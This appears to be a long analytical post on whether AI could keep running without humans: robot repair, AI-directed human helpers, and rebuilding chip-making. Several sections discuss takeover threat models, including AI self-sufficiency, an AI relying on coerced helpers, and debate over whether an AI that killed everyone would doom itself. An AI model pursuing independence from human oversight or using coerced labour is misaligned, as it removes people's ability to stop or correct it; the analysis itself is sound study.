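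A robot with a 76% success rate would have a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But a failed attempt may bend a connector or pull out a neighbouring cable, and survivors' spare parts are limited. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) reports that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple jobs.

Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cabling at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that the robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Other robots in the trials restart servers and reseat loose components. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300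 systems, and some of its stock-checking robots have grey-scale cameras that can't tell a green warning light from a red one.

Robots also struggle with long or unfamiliar jobs. The company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on everyday tasks such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that it succeeded 52% of the time and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. Training it for the sock task alone took 176 demonstrations. The company's newest model can remember what it has done for up to 15 minutes, which is too short for rewiring a battery bank.

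All of these results depend on today's robot software, so they may not tell us much about a robot controlled by a superintelligent AI. General models are already useful for controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed to control machines, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. A much more capable AI could probably learn to handle a new connector from a few careful attempts. But better software can't give a robot's hands a sense of touch or stop its wires from breaking.

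### Numbers and working life

Humanoid robots are still rare compared with accelerators. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counts for the first half of the year differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, but also reports a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. In Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of another industry body puts China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97% of the total.

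Even the highest figure gives far less than one humanoid robot per hundred accelerators. Many of the robots are also in the wrong place, since Chinese firms make nearly all of them and most accelerators are probably in the United States. Few do anything like maintenance, and more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

Makers rarely publish how many hours their robots run between failures. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* comes closest to providing this figure. Over an 11-month deployment, the company's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours of running time. Figure describes the hardware failures as minimal but doesn't say how many there were. The forearm failed most often, because it fits wrist motors, moving cables and a circuit board into a small, hot space.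 Figure removed that board and the moving cables from its next model.

Robot hands wear out even faster. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (Peng, 2026), an article on the short lives of robot parts, quotes a robot company whose hands, bought from a supplier, broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. The supplier calls this an isolated case and says its hands have survived up to a million cycles under load in tests. An engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ says leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so its hands last one or two months. Simple two-finger grippers last much longer but can't handle as many kinds of object.

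A repair robot would use its hands far less. At 500 grasps a day, the same hands would last 600 to 1,000 days. Delays would also matter less than they do in a factory. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a production line with 99% reliability is down for about five hours a month, and a stoppage can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Survivors would hardly notice five hours without their server.

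### Byrnes's two robots

Byrnes proposed a thought experiment about whether an AI could manage with robots alone. In it, every human dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip with a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can also build more robots from scrap for the copies to operate. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

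Byrnes asked the question in reply to his opponent in the debate over electricity, a commenter who had argued that robots, chips and solar cells all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes expected the solar cells and GPUs to last for decades. There would be GPUs in every house on the street and, he guessed, hundreds of millions more in data centres. That figure is probably several times too high, but two robots would still never run out of chips to collect. If one robot broke, the other could mend it. Students had already built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

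The commenter replied that the AI would run out of power within two weeks, but admitted to having missed its solar panel when Byrnes pointed it out. The commenter then agreed that, with power independent of the grid, such an AI could rebuild supply chains from nothing, though painfully and slowly. This conceded too much, because solar power doesn't repair a worn-out wrist. Based on the evidence about robot hands, "weeks or months" is a fair estimate for a robot that works at a warehouse's pace, but much too short for one that works gently.

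In a related discussion, another commenter doubted that robots could multiply this way, because each robot built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than its builder, and building it would wear the builder out. Suppose each of the two original robots can build three more before it fails, and each generation's robots can build 30% fewer than the previous generation's. The robots would increase from the original 2 to about 19 in the fourth generation built, then fall to fewer than one by the eighth. If quality falls in every generation, the robots eventually die out, however many the first ones can build.

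But quality needn't fall every time. New robots would contain factory-made motors and bearings from abandoned machines, and these would be no worse than the ones in the first two robots until the good scrap ran out. Careful methods can also produce tools more accurate than the ones that made them. Machinists, for example, can make three metal plates almost perfectly flat by scraping each against the other two in turn. The objection therefore applies mainly to parts that the robots would have to make from raw metal rather than collect.

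The small number of robots is a more serious problem. Suppose each robot works ten hours a day and breaks down once every 1,000 working hours. The others need 20 working hours to repair it and can repair only one robot at a time. If every robot is broken at once, none can make repairs and the experiment ends.

| Robots at the start | Chance that all are broken at once within ten years |
|---|---|
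| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.6% |

The failure rate and repair time are guesses, and a fire or flood could destroy all four robots at once. Still, the AI's first project should clearly be a third robot. Faults that the robots can't repair matter even more. If one fault in 20 is beyond repair, a robot lasts about five and a half years on average, and two robots would have to find or build a replacement every two or three years.

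Each robot also needs chips to control it. Byrnes noted that some people expect the AI to need 10,000 good GPUs for every robot it operates in real time, in which case it might never find enough. Another commenter thought the chips in a self-driving car would be about enough for one robot. That seems closer to current practice, since He and colleagues ran their robot arm's software on a single gaming graphics card.

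### The first part they could not repair

Most parts of a robot are fairly easy to repair or replace with scrap. Electric bicycles and power tools contain strong motors, cars contain wire and bearings, and phones contain cameras. A robot's battery lasts only an hour or two between charges, but the cells in an electric car could make hundreds of replacement batteries, until those cells aged too.

The hand is probably the first part that robots couldn't restore from ordinary scrap. It contains tiny gears, thin cables and sensors that household machines don't have, and it wears out sooner than the rest of the body. A robot with one good hand might manage to thread a new cable through its worn one, but once every robot had lost its fine grip, none could do such delicate work. Wires inside the arm would also fail early, because repeated bending breaks them. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires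 to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times.

If their hands failed, the robots could keep working with two-finger grippers made from car window motors and some steel. With these they could carry panels, brush away dust, swap whole servers and turn large screws, but they would struggle to unplug a small connector in a full rack or solder a new capacitor. They would therefore throw away servers that a person could have mended, and use up spares much faster. They could delay this by doing delicate work before their fingers failed, such as fitting every connector with a large handle.

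Other humanoid robots are the best source of replacement hands. Suppose the two robots have four hands between them, each making 500 grasps a day, and their town has a warehouse with 100 robots of the same model. Counting only wear from grasping, the 200 spare hands would last 80 to 140 years. But grease, seals and plastics would deteriorate long before then, so a few decades is a reasonable hope. In a town with no other humanoids, the original hands might wear out within three years.

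Distance also limits what the robots can collect. Agility's Digit, a humanoid that works in warehouses, keeps an hour of battery in reserve in case of delays. A robot with a two-hour battery and the same reserve could walk for an hour. At 4 kilometres an hour, it could go 2 kilometres out and return. It could therefore search a circle of about 12.5 square kilometres, which in a suburb would include thousands of homes. To bring back a solar panel or a server, it would need a cart or an electric van and a clear road.

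Before a collapse, a developer could make all of this easier by designing a site that robots can service. In Turyshev's design for a one-megawatt data centre in orbit, robots do the routine servicing on standard, removable units, and visiting robots replace any local ones that fail. The design reserves 3 to 7.5 tonnes (3 to 7.5 kilograms per kilowatt) for equipment that makes repairs possible. Turyshev's version for a gigawatt of computing still includes human technical staff, and no one has built either version.

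### How many humans AI still needs

Byrnes's robots start with what is left of an industrial economy. Cotra's self-sufficient AI is harder to achieve, because it has to go on copying itself indefinitely. It would have to maintain its buildings and power supply, mine materials and make its own chips. An AI might be clever enough to run a power station and still not be self-sufficient, because people had never built the robots it would need.

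Cotra also suggests weaker grades of self-sufficiency, which measure how many humans a population of AIs still needs and how skilled they must be. An AI that needs a million trained specialists is much further from self-sufficiency than one that needs a thousand people who can follow instructions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, counting everyone from miners to power-station staff. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks.

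In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI might no longer need humans. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

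Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks software is a bigger obstacle than hardware, and that developers will solve this much as they did for language, by training one general model on a very wide range of tasks. AI companies would then quickly automate their own supply chains because it would be profitable. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that reproduce like bacteria. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

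Lee bases his case on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. He also points to Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled 99% of situations correctly years before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver. His biggest worry about humanoids is repair. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, while a human body can work for 30 years and heal its own cuts. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site.

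Production figures from 2026 fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's. If makers ship as many humanoids in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total by Counterpoint's count will be about 54,000. If production then doubles every year, they will have built 3.4 million by the end of 2031 and 110 million by the end of 2036. Lee said that rapid growth in cheap, reliable robots would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, and Unitree's average price fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But these figures don't show that the robots are reliable, and if their hands lasted two months, a hundred million robots would need 1.2 billion new hands a year.

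Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Such a robot would greatly help a scavenging AI that had a stock of parts. Making motors and circuit boards is much harder than assembling a robot from them.

Scavenging requires far less than Cotra's milestone. A few robots that keep one server running don't need to multiply, and they don't need to mine, refine or manufacture anything until the spares run out. An AI could therefore manage this years before it was self-sufficient. On present evidence, robots built in 2026 could probably keep a well-prepared site going for months if a very capable AI controlled them, and perhaps for some years with plenty of spare hands. No one has yet left robots to run a server room for that long.

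### Human hands with an AI in charge

Human survivors would have much better hands than robots. Cotra describes unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. A farmer who has never opened a computer could replace a power supply this way, with the AI saying which screw to turn and when to stop. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. It would need very little equipment, because any old smartphone has a camera, a microphone and a speaker or earphone connection.

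Having human helpers follow an AI's repair instructions would be a small step from current practice. The diagnostic system in *HardwareDx* already decides which repair a technician should try next. Some of Meta's data-centre workers complain that the company no longer wants people who can solve hard problems, only "smart hands" who can follow an AI's instructions.

If the AI's power supply fails, its server stops and it can no longer give helpers instructions through an earpiece, so they have to repair the power supply without its guidance. At least two or three people should practise the main repairs with the AI switched off, using printed instructions. A small model on a second computer could also guide them through the repairs.

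The number of people depends on the size of the site. Large AI data centres typically employ between 15 and 300 people, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*, and Meta's enormous Hyperion site in Louisiana expects to have 1,000 permanent jobs. A single 10-kilowatt server with solar panels would need far fewer. No one has measured the work, but a rough estimate is possible:

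| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Panels and wiring | 6 |
| Batteries | 3 |
| Server and cooling | 4 |
| Repairs and testing of spares | 6 |
| Journeys to fetch spares | 8 |
| Checking copies of the weights | 1 |
| Total without guards | 28 |
| One guard at all hours | 168 |

The technical work is less than one full-time job. Guarding the server takes six times as long, which brings the total to about five full-time workers. A village that built its houses around the server could save most of that labour, because someone would always be nearby.

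Those five people need others to grow their food. If eight in ten working adults must farm, as in many pre-industrial societies, it takes 25 working adults to free five from farming, which leaves nobody to be a midwife or a blacksmith. A community of a few hundred is more realistic, and it would have enough young people to train as replacements. Lee thinks a society run through cameras and earpieces would need tens of millions of people to keep a modern economy going. A village that lives on old spare parts can manage with far fewer until the parts run out.

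### What the AI offers in return

In a village with 160 farmers, moving five of them to work on the server would cut the harvest by about 3%. The AI would make up for that loss if its advice on seed, soil and pests raised yields by slightly more than 3%. It could also tell a parent whether a child's fever was dangerous, explain how to make water safe, and help a mechanic get a tractor running. Books contain much of this knowledge, but the AI could also apply it to a particular case, such as a photograph of a rash. One server can answer many people at once, so a dozen villages with radios could share it and take turns sending workers.

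The AI would be most valuable in the first years, when survivors knew least and mistakes would kill the most people, but they would also have the least time and food to spare for it then. Later they would have more of both, but they would already have learned much of what they needed. If the AI taught them well, they would have less and less reason to feed its technicians, unless they still wanted its help with harder problems such as new diseases.

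### Why people might refuse

Lee doubts that people would put up with orders through an earpiece all day, and hopes they wouldn't. Survivors could reasonably object even to a helpful AI. Few of them could check its advice, and one wrong answer about a poisonous plant might end their trust in it. Whoever controlled the server might use it to rule the village. Neighbours might try to steal the server, so a community could conclude that it was safer without one. If people blamed AI for the collapse, they might refuse its help before it offered any.

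Human helpers would have more reason to refuse to work for the AI if they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. As long as it needs their labour, they can stop it by leaving, which gives them some protection. Each robot added to the site weakens that protection. A cautious village might accept the AI's advice about crops and wells but decline to repair its robots.

An AI might keep running even if most people refused to help it. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of humans, it could rely on a few who had been coerced or had willingly taken its side. A scavenging site needs about five people, so the server would still have its staff if 995 of a thousand survivors refused to help, unless those who refused cut off the helpers' food or destroyed the machine.

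## Making replacement chips

A village or a team of robots can keep a server running only while usable spares last. After that, they would have to make new chips, which nobody has ever done without a large industrial economy to supply the materials. Survivors who looked after their existing chips might have a few decades to work out how to make replacements. They would need very few, and these could be far worse than today's chips.

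### From quartz to a working chip

Chip-making starts with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. An electric furnace heats it with carbon to about 2,000 °C, and the carbon removes the oxygen. The remaining silicon is about 99% pure, which is far too impure for a chip. Refiners react it with hydrogen chloride, distil the resulting liquid and let silicon settle out of the vapour onto hot rods. This leaves roughly one foreign atom in a billion. They then melt the silicon in a quartz crucible, slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs called wafers.

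The fab builds the circuit on the wafer in layers. Most of the circuit consists of transistors, which are switches. The voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A typical layer goes like this:

1. A machine covers the wafer with a thin film. Heating the wafer in steam grows silicon dioxide, an insulator. Other films come from gases such as silane, which is toxic and explosive.
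2. Another machine spins the wafer to spread a light-sensitive liquid, photoresist, over the film.
3. A lithography machine shines light onto the resist through a photomask, a glass plate that carries the layer's pattern.
4. A developing liquid washes away the resist that the light reached.
5. Acid or a reactive gas etches away the film where the resist has gone. On some layers the fab also adds boron or phosphorus atoms to the bare silicon, which changes how it conducts.
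6. Solvents remove the rest of the resist, and acids and very pure water clean the wafer for the next layer.

The last layers are metal wires that join the transistors. In the final stages, according to TechTarget's *Semiconductor fab*, pins touch the wafer to find defective chips, and workers cut up the wafer, attach the good chips to metal frames and mould a casing around them. An accelerator's package, which joins the processor to its stacks of memory, is harder to make.

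| Stage | What it uses up |
|---|---|
| Purifying silicon | Quartz, carbon, hydrogen chloride, hydrogen, a lot of electricity |
| Growing crystals | Quartz crucibles, argon |
| Adding films | Oxygen, silane and other gases, metals |
| Lithography | Photoresist, developer, photomasks |
| Etching and doping | Hydrofluoric acid or fluorine gases, boron and phosphorus compounds |
| Cleaning | Acids, solvents, thousands of litres of pure water per wafer |
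| Packaging | Metal frames, solder, fine wire, resin |

### Why the supply chain is so deep

Much of the complexity comes from making transistors small. A lens can separate two points of light only if they are at least

d = 0.61 λ / NA

apart, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. With violet light of 410 nanometres and an NA of 0.25, d is 1,000 nanometres, or 1 micrometre. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives 25 nanometres, and further tricks take them somewhat lower.

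Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it depends on German firms for the mirrors and lasers. Those firms have their own specialised suppliers.

A typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Building one costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years. Making a leading-edge chip takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months. Companies accept this expense and complexity because specialised suppliers can spread their costs over millions of chips. A group that wanted only a few dozen chips could make very different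 choices.

Chip-making machines themselves contain chips, which would be a serious problem for a society that had none, but survivors of a collapse would at least have old chips to control their equipment.

### Would losing the supply chain doom an AI?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The AI Impacts post mentioned earlier replies that the AI would probably die too, because it depends on people to run the power stations and make the spare parts. Only a few key companies handle each step in producing GPUs, and much of their knowledge passes from one engineer to another through apprenticeship.

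The post is about whether an AI would choose to kill everyone, but its reasoning also applies to an AI whose suppliers die in a war or pandemic it did not cause. It answers four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. The reply is that it couldn't be confident of this without testing the whole chain, so it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tried. Good robot hands wouldn't settle the matter, since people have good hands and still find these skills hard to learn.
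- It might test the skills first. People would notice an AI that ran its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice a hidden motive.
- It might enslave or persuade the experts. It would need all the relevant ones, and they are spread across the world.
- It might not care about surviving. The post accepts that its argument fails for an AI with no long-term goals, but says such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

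These replies make a good case that killing everyone would be reckless, but they are weaker evidence that an AI couldn't recover after a collapse, when it can no longer wait. The reply about testing also applies only if the AI has something to hide. An aligned AI could practise chip-making openly, and its developers might well pay for the factory.

Readers raised further objections on LessWrong, where the post appears as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One said that an AI able to kill everyone at once would presumably have made itself independent first. Another suggested that it might find a much simpler way to manufacture its hardware, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn. The same reader thought an AI could probably recover any human know-how if it knew that people had once had it and could see and handle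 things as well as they could. But this reader still expected the easiest path to independence to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog post complained that the post never tries to solve the problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The complaint seems fair. For example, the post's estimate of how long GPUs last doesn't account for running them cooler or keeping spares in storage.

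### Tacit knowledge

Lee makes the strongest case that machines and manuals wouldn't be enough. In a debate with Cotra, Lee says that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Intel's practice supports this view. It long had a policy of copying every detail of an existing fab when it opened a new one, because its engineers couldn't always tell which details mattered.

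Cotra answers that companies may already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. Cotra also suggests that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be hugely profitable, since he expects fabs to have automated most routine tasks already, leaving work such as mending a machine in the middle of the night, which takes a person with very specific knowledge. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the leading manufacturer, TSMC, can make, so there is strong pressure to build more fabs and find people or machines to run them.

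Cotra's first answer helps survivors only if somebody automated a fab before the collapse and the trained system also survived. The second depends on how quickly the survivors can experiment and how much material each experiment uses. If a full production run takes three months, the AI can learn from only 40 successive runs in ten years, though it could test single steps more often. Each failure also uses up chemicals that may be irreplaceable. A simpler process would be much easier to learn, because one run might take a day.

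### Chips from garages and universities

Sam Zeloof made his first integrated circuit in a garage in 2018, while he was still at school. It had six transistors. Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home-Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018) reports that the process had four masks and 66 steps, which took him 12 hours.

Zeloof's *Second IC* describes a later chip with 100 transistors and gates 10 micrometres long, the same length as in Intel's first processor, released in 1971. A dozen copies on one piece of silicon gave him 1,200 transistors, about half as many as the Intel processor. Of the 15 chips he had made, he knew of one that worked completely and two in which about 80% of the transistors worked. He used impure chemicals and had no cleanroom.

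Students at Carnegie Mellon University turned an empty room into a fab, the Hacker Fab, that made working transistors within one semester, according to ECEDHA's *Hacker Fab*. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes the fab's lithography machine, which costs about $3,000. A digital projector shines the pattern through a microscope lens onto the chip, so the machine needs no photomask. Each exposure takes eight seconds and covers about 1 by 0.6 millimetres, and the machine then moves the chip to expose the next area.

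This machine can draw features of 2 micrometres, and the fab reliably makes transistors with 5-micrometre gates. The students have made hundreds of devices, and two other universities have built copies of the machine. But the machine can misalign layers by 5 micrometres, so a circuit needs wide margins around each transistor.

Japan's Minimal Fab is a more professional system that makes chips on half-inch wafers. In *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*, Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe its machines as 29 cm wide, 45 cm deep and 1.44 metres high. They aimed for a fab that costs a thousandth as much as a conventional one. The research institute AIST, which helped to develop Minimal Fab, says in *Minimal Fab* that the system needs no cleanroom.

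In 2019 an engineer from Japan's space agency, JAXA, used these machines to make a working chip with around 1,000 transistors (*Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System*, 2019). The engineer was a circuit designer, not a chip-making specialist. Computers hold the full procedure and run the equipment, so according to JAXA the operator needs no special skills. This is good evidence that engineers can write down enough to make a simple chip, though somebody still has to know how to repair the machines.

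None of these small fabs is close to making an AI accelerator. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, 80 million times as many as JAXA's chip.

### What small fabs still have to buy

Zeloof avoided some of the hardest steps by buying wafers that already had a layer of insulator and a layer of silicon for the gates, so he didn't need silane, or sulphuric acid for cleaning. A box of 25 wafers, each 20 cm across, cost him $45 on eBay, and he called it a lifetime supply. Most of his chemicals came from ordinary shops, including hydrofluoric acid in rust remover.

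Survivors could do much the same, because clean wafers keep for a long time in sealed boxes. The industry ships more than 12 billion square inches of silicon a year, or about 8 million square metres. A tiny share of one week's production would supply a small fab for decades, so the fab would not need to refine quartz.

Photoresist is a bigger problem. It usually expires within about a year, and Zeloof found that suppliers wouldn't sell it to a private address. He spent two weeks trying to make an early Kodak photoresist with under $50 of glassware, but didn't finish. An AI that knew more chemistry could probably do better, if somebody could find or make the ingredients.

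Chipmaking machines also wear out. Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded a company, now called Fab2, that aims to make all of its own machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, it designs and builds every tool in its fabs, down to the pumps, valves and gas lines. The company had around 84 employees in May 2026. If it succeeds, its fabs would be much easier to preserve than one that relies on hundreds of suppliers, because a single set of drawings would cover all the equipment. They would still need metal, electronics and chemicals from outside.

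TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* describes InchFab, another company that is shrinking chip-making equipment. InchFab believes that a fab's costs depend more on how busy it is than on the size of its wafers. A survivors' fab would be idle most of the time, but it wouldn't need to make a profit.

Tom's Hardware reports that Zeloof's garage chips had features down to about 300 nanometres. Zeloof himself gives 10 micrometres for his working transistors, so the smaller figure probably refers to test patterns. The difference matters because a large model needs enormous numbers of transistors. Fab2 uses electron beams to draw much smaller features without an EUV machine.

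### Drawing circuits with an electron beam

Byrnes argues that a minimal supply chain for chips could be far simpler than the real one, which companies have optimised for cost. His main example is electron-beam lithography. He says the machines can draw finer lines than EUV and are vastly easier to build, but are very slow. To make up for this, an AI rebuilding its own industry might fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them, which no human economy would do.

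The machine works much like an electron microscope. A high voltage accelerates electrons from a heated or very sharp tip, and magnetic lenses focus them to a spot a few nanometres wide. Electric or magnetic fields then steer the beam across a wafer coated with electron-sensitive resist. A device called a blanker turns the beam aside wherever the resist should stay unexposed. The computer draws the pattern directly, without a photomask. The electrons' wavelength is so short that it hardly limits the detail. The main limit is that electrons scatter in the resist and wafer, exposing the areas around the spot.

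The beam has to deliver a certain electric charge to each square centimetre of resist, known as the dose. The minimum exposure time is

t = D × A / I

where D is the dose, A is the area to expose and I is the beam current. Take a die (a single chip before packaging) of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100's processor, with 30 layers. If the pattern fills 30% of each layer, the beam must expose 2.4 square centimetres a layer. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, that takes 240 microcoulombs. A current of 10 nanoamperes delivers 0.01 microcoulombs a second, so each layer takes 24,000 seconds, or 6.7 hours. All 30 take 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

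The current is realistic. JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* lists a range of 0.05 to 400 nanoamperes for a machine that can draw lines 8 nanometres wide. The University of Southampton's *Electron beam lithography facility* lists a range of 0.1 to 200 nanoamperes for its machine.

The dose is at the low end. The University of Texas at Austin's *Ebeam Resist Recipes* gives 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre for a sensitive resist called ZEP, but 300 to 420 for PMMA. Small features can need a higher dose. In tests at Georgia Tech, ZEP needed 250 to draw circles 100 nanometres across at the correct size, and 360 for circles of 50 or 80 nanometres.

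PMMA would still be attractive after a collapse because it is ordinary acrylic plastic. Zeloof notes that acrylic dissolved in a solvent works as a resist, so survivors could perhaps make resist from scrap acrylic.

| Resist and dose (microcoulombs per square cm) | Beam current (nanoamperes) | Time for one die |
|---|---|---|
| ZEP, 100 | 10 | 8.3 days |
| ZEP for fine features, 360 | 10 | 30 days |
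| PMMA, 400 | 10 | 33 days |
| ZEP, 100 | 100 | 20 hours |
| ZEP for fine features, 360 | 100 | 3 days |

A higher current saves time but gives a coarser pattern. The machine draws in tiny steps, or shots, and can make only so many a second. If it makes f shots a second, each delivers a charge of I/f, and this has to equal the dose times the area of the shot. The smallest spacing between shots is therefore

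s = √(I / (D × f))

In a University of Houston example, a machine makes 12 million shots a second. With a dose of 200 and a current of 1 nanoampere, the spacing s is about 6.5 nanometres, which the machine has to round up to 10. At 10 nanoamperes the writing is ten times as fast, but the spacing grows to 30 nanometres. JEOL's newer machine makes up to 200 million shots a second. At 100 nanoamperes and a dose of 100, its spacing would be 22 nanometres, fine enough for features of 130 nanometres. High currents also widen the beam, so they suit older designs better than the latest ones.

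### What the formula leaves out

The beam can reach only a small area, or field, before the machine has to move the wafer. JEOL's machine has a field at most 1 millimetre wide, so an 8-square-centimetre die needs about 800 fields a layer, or 24,000 for 30 layers. If each move takes one second, including the wait for vibrations to die down, the moves add nearly seven hours; at ten seconds each, they add almost three days.

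The machine also has to find marks from earlier layers and line up the new pattern with them. JEOL gives an accuracy of 9 nanometres both for this alignment and for joining neighbouring fields. The beam drifts over several hours, so the operator must keep recalibrating it. Loading a wafer takes extra time because the machine has to pump out the air. A long power cut in the middle of a layer could ruin the die. The chip also needs all the other manufacturing steps, from growing films to etching.

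Defects could matter more than any of these delays. If there are n fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the share of dies that work is

Y = e^(−nA)

where A is now the area of the whole die. A good modern fab might have 0.1 defects per square centimetre, so about 45% of 8-square-centimetre dies would work. With one defect per square centimetre, only one die in 3,000 would. At eight days each, a single beam would take 68 years on average to make one good die. Dies of a quarter of a square centimetre would be a much better choice, because 78% of them would work even at the higher defect rate. Survivors could then join many small chips together on a circuit board, at some cost in speed and power.

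Building the machine may be easier than running it well. For decades, laboratories have converted electron microscopes into lithography machines that can draw lines of about 20 nanometres. Zeloof converted one at home, but his electronics could place the beam at only 4,096 points along each side of the picture, or about one every 240 nanometres across a 1-millimetre field. At first, his blanker also never turned the beam fully off. Universities have many electron microscopes, so survivors might find several to convert, but the converted machines would be slower and less accurate than JEOL's machine.

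Byrnes's warehouses are for an AI that wants to expand. A group that runs a single server needs only one or two replacement accelerators a year, and one beam, at eight days a die, makes about 44 dies a year before discarding defective ones. If the group needs many identical chips, it can use the beam only to make photomasks and then print the chips with light. A conventional single-beam machine takes over 30 hours to write a mask of 10 by 13 cm, so a set of 30 masks would take five or six weeks. An optical machine from an old fab could then print thousands of chips from them.

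### Running a large model on old technology

Chip-makers reached the 130-nanometre generation around 2001. It is a plausible target for survivors because its machines use ordinary lenses and some fabs still run it. The American company SkyWater has published the design rules for its version. An abandoned 130-nanometre fab might be the best place to start.

A 130-nanometre chip does far less computation for its area than a modern AI accelerator. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra, a 130-nanometre graphics chip from 2004, had 222 million transistors on 287 square millimetres, or about 0.8 million per square millimetre. The H100 has about 98 million per square millimetre, so the older technology needs about 127 times the area for the same number of transistors. It also runs at perhaps a quarter of the speed. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 would therefore take roughly 500 times as much processor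 area, or 0.4 square metres of silicon.

The energy penalty is smaller. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that a 16-bit multiplication and addition took about 1.5 picojoules on a 45-nanometre chip. Switching energy grows roughly with the size of a circuit's features times the square of its voltage, so going from 45 nanometres at 0.9 volts to 130 nanometres at 1.3 volts raises the energy about sixfold, to 9 picojoules. An H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, including everything else on the chip. Matching the H100's 500 trillion of these a second with 130-nanometre chips would take 4.5 kilowatts for the arithmetic alone, and perhaps several times that in total.

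But a few people who want answers from a model don't need all that arithmetic. One of the Kimi K2 models has a trillion parameters at 4 bits each and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 9 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, a token takes about 0.3 joules. Writing five tokens a second, about as fast as people read, would need only 1.5 watts for arithmetic.

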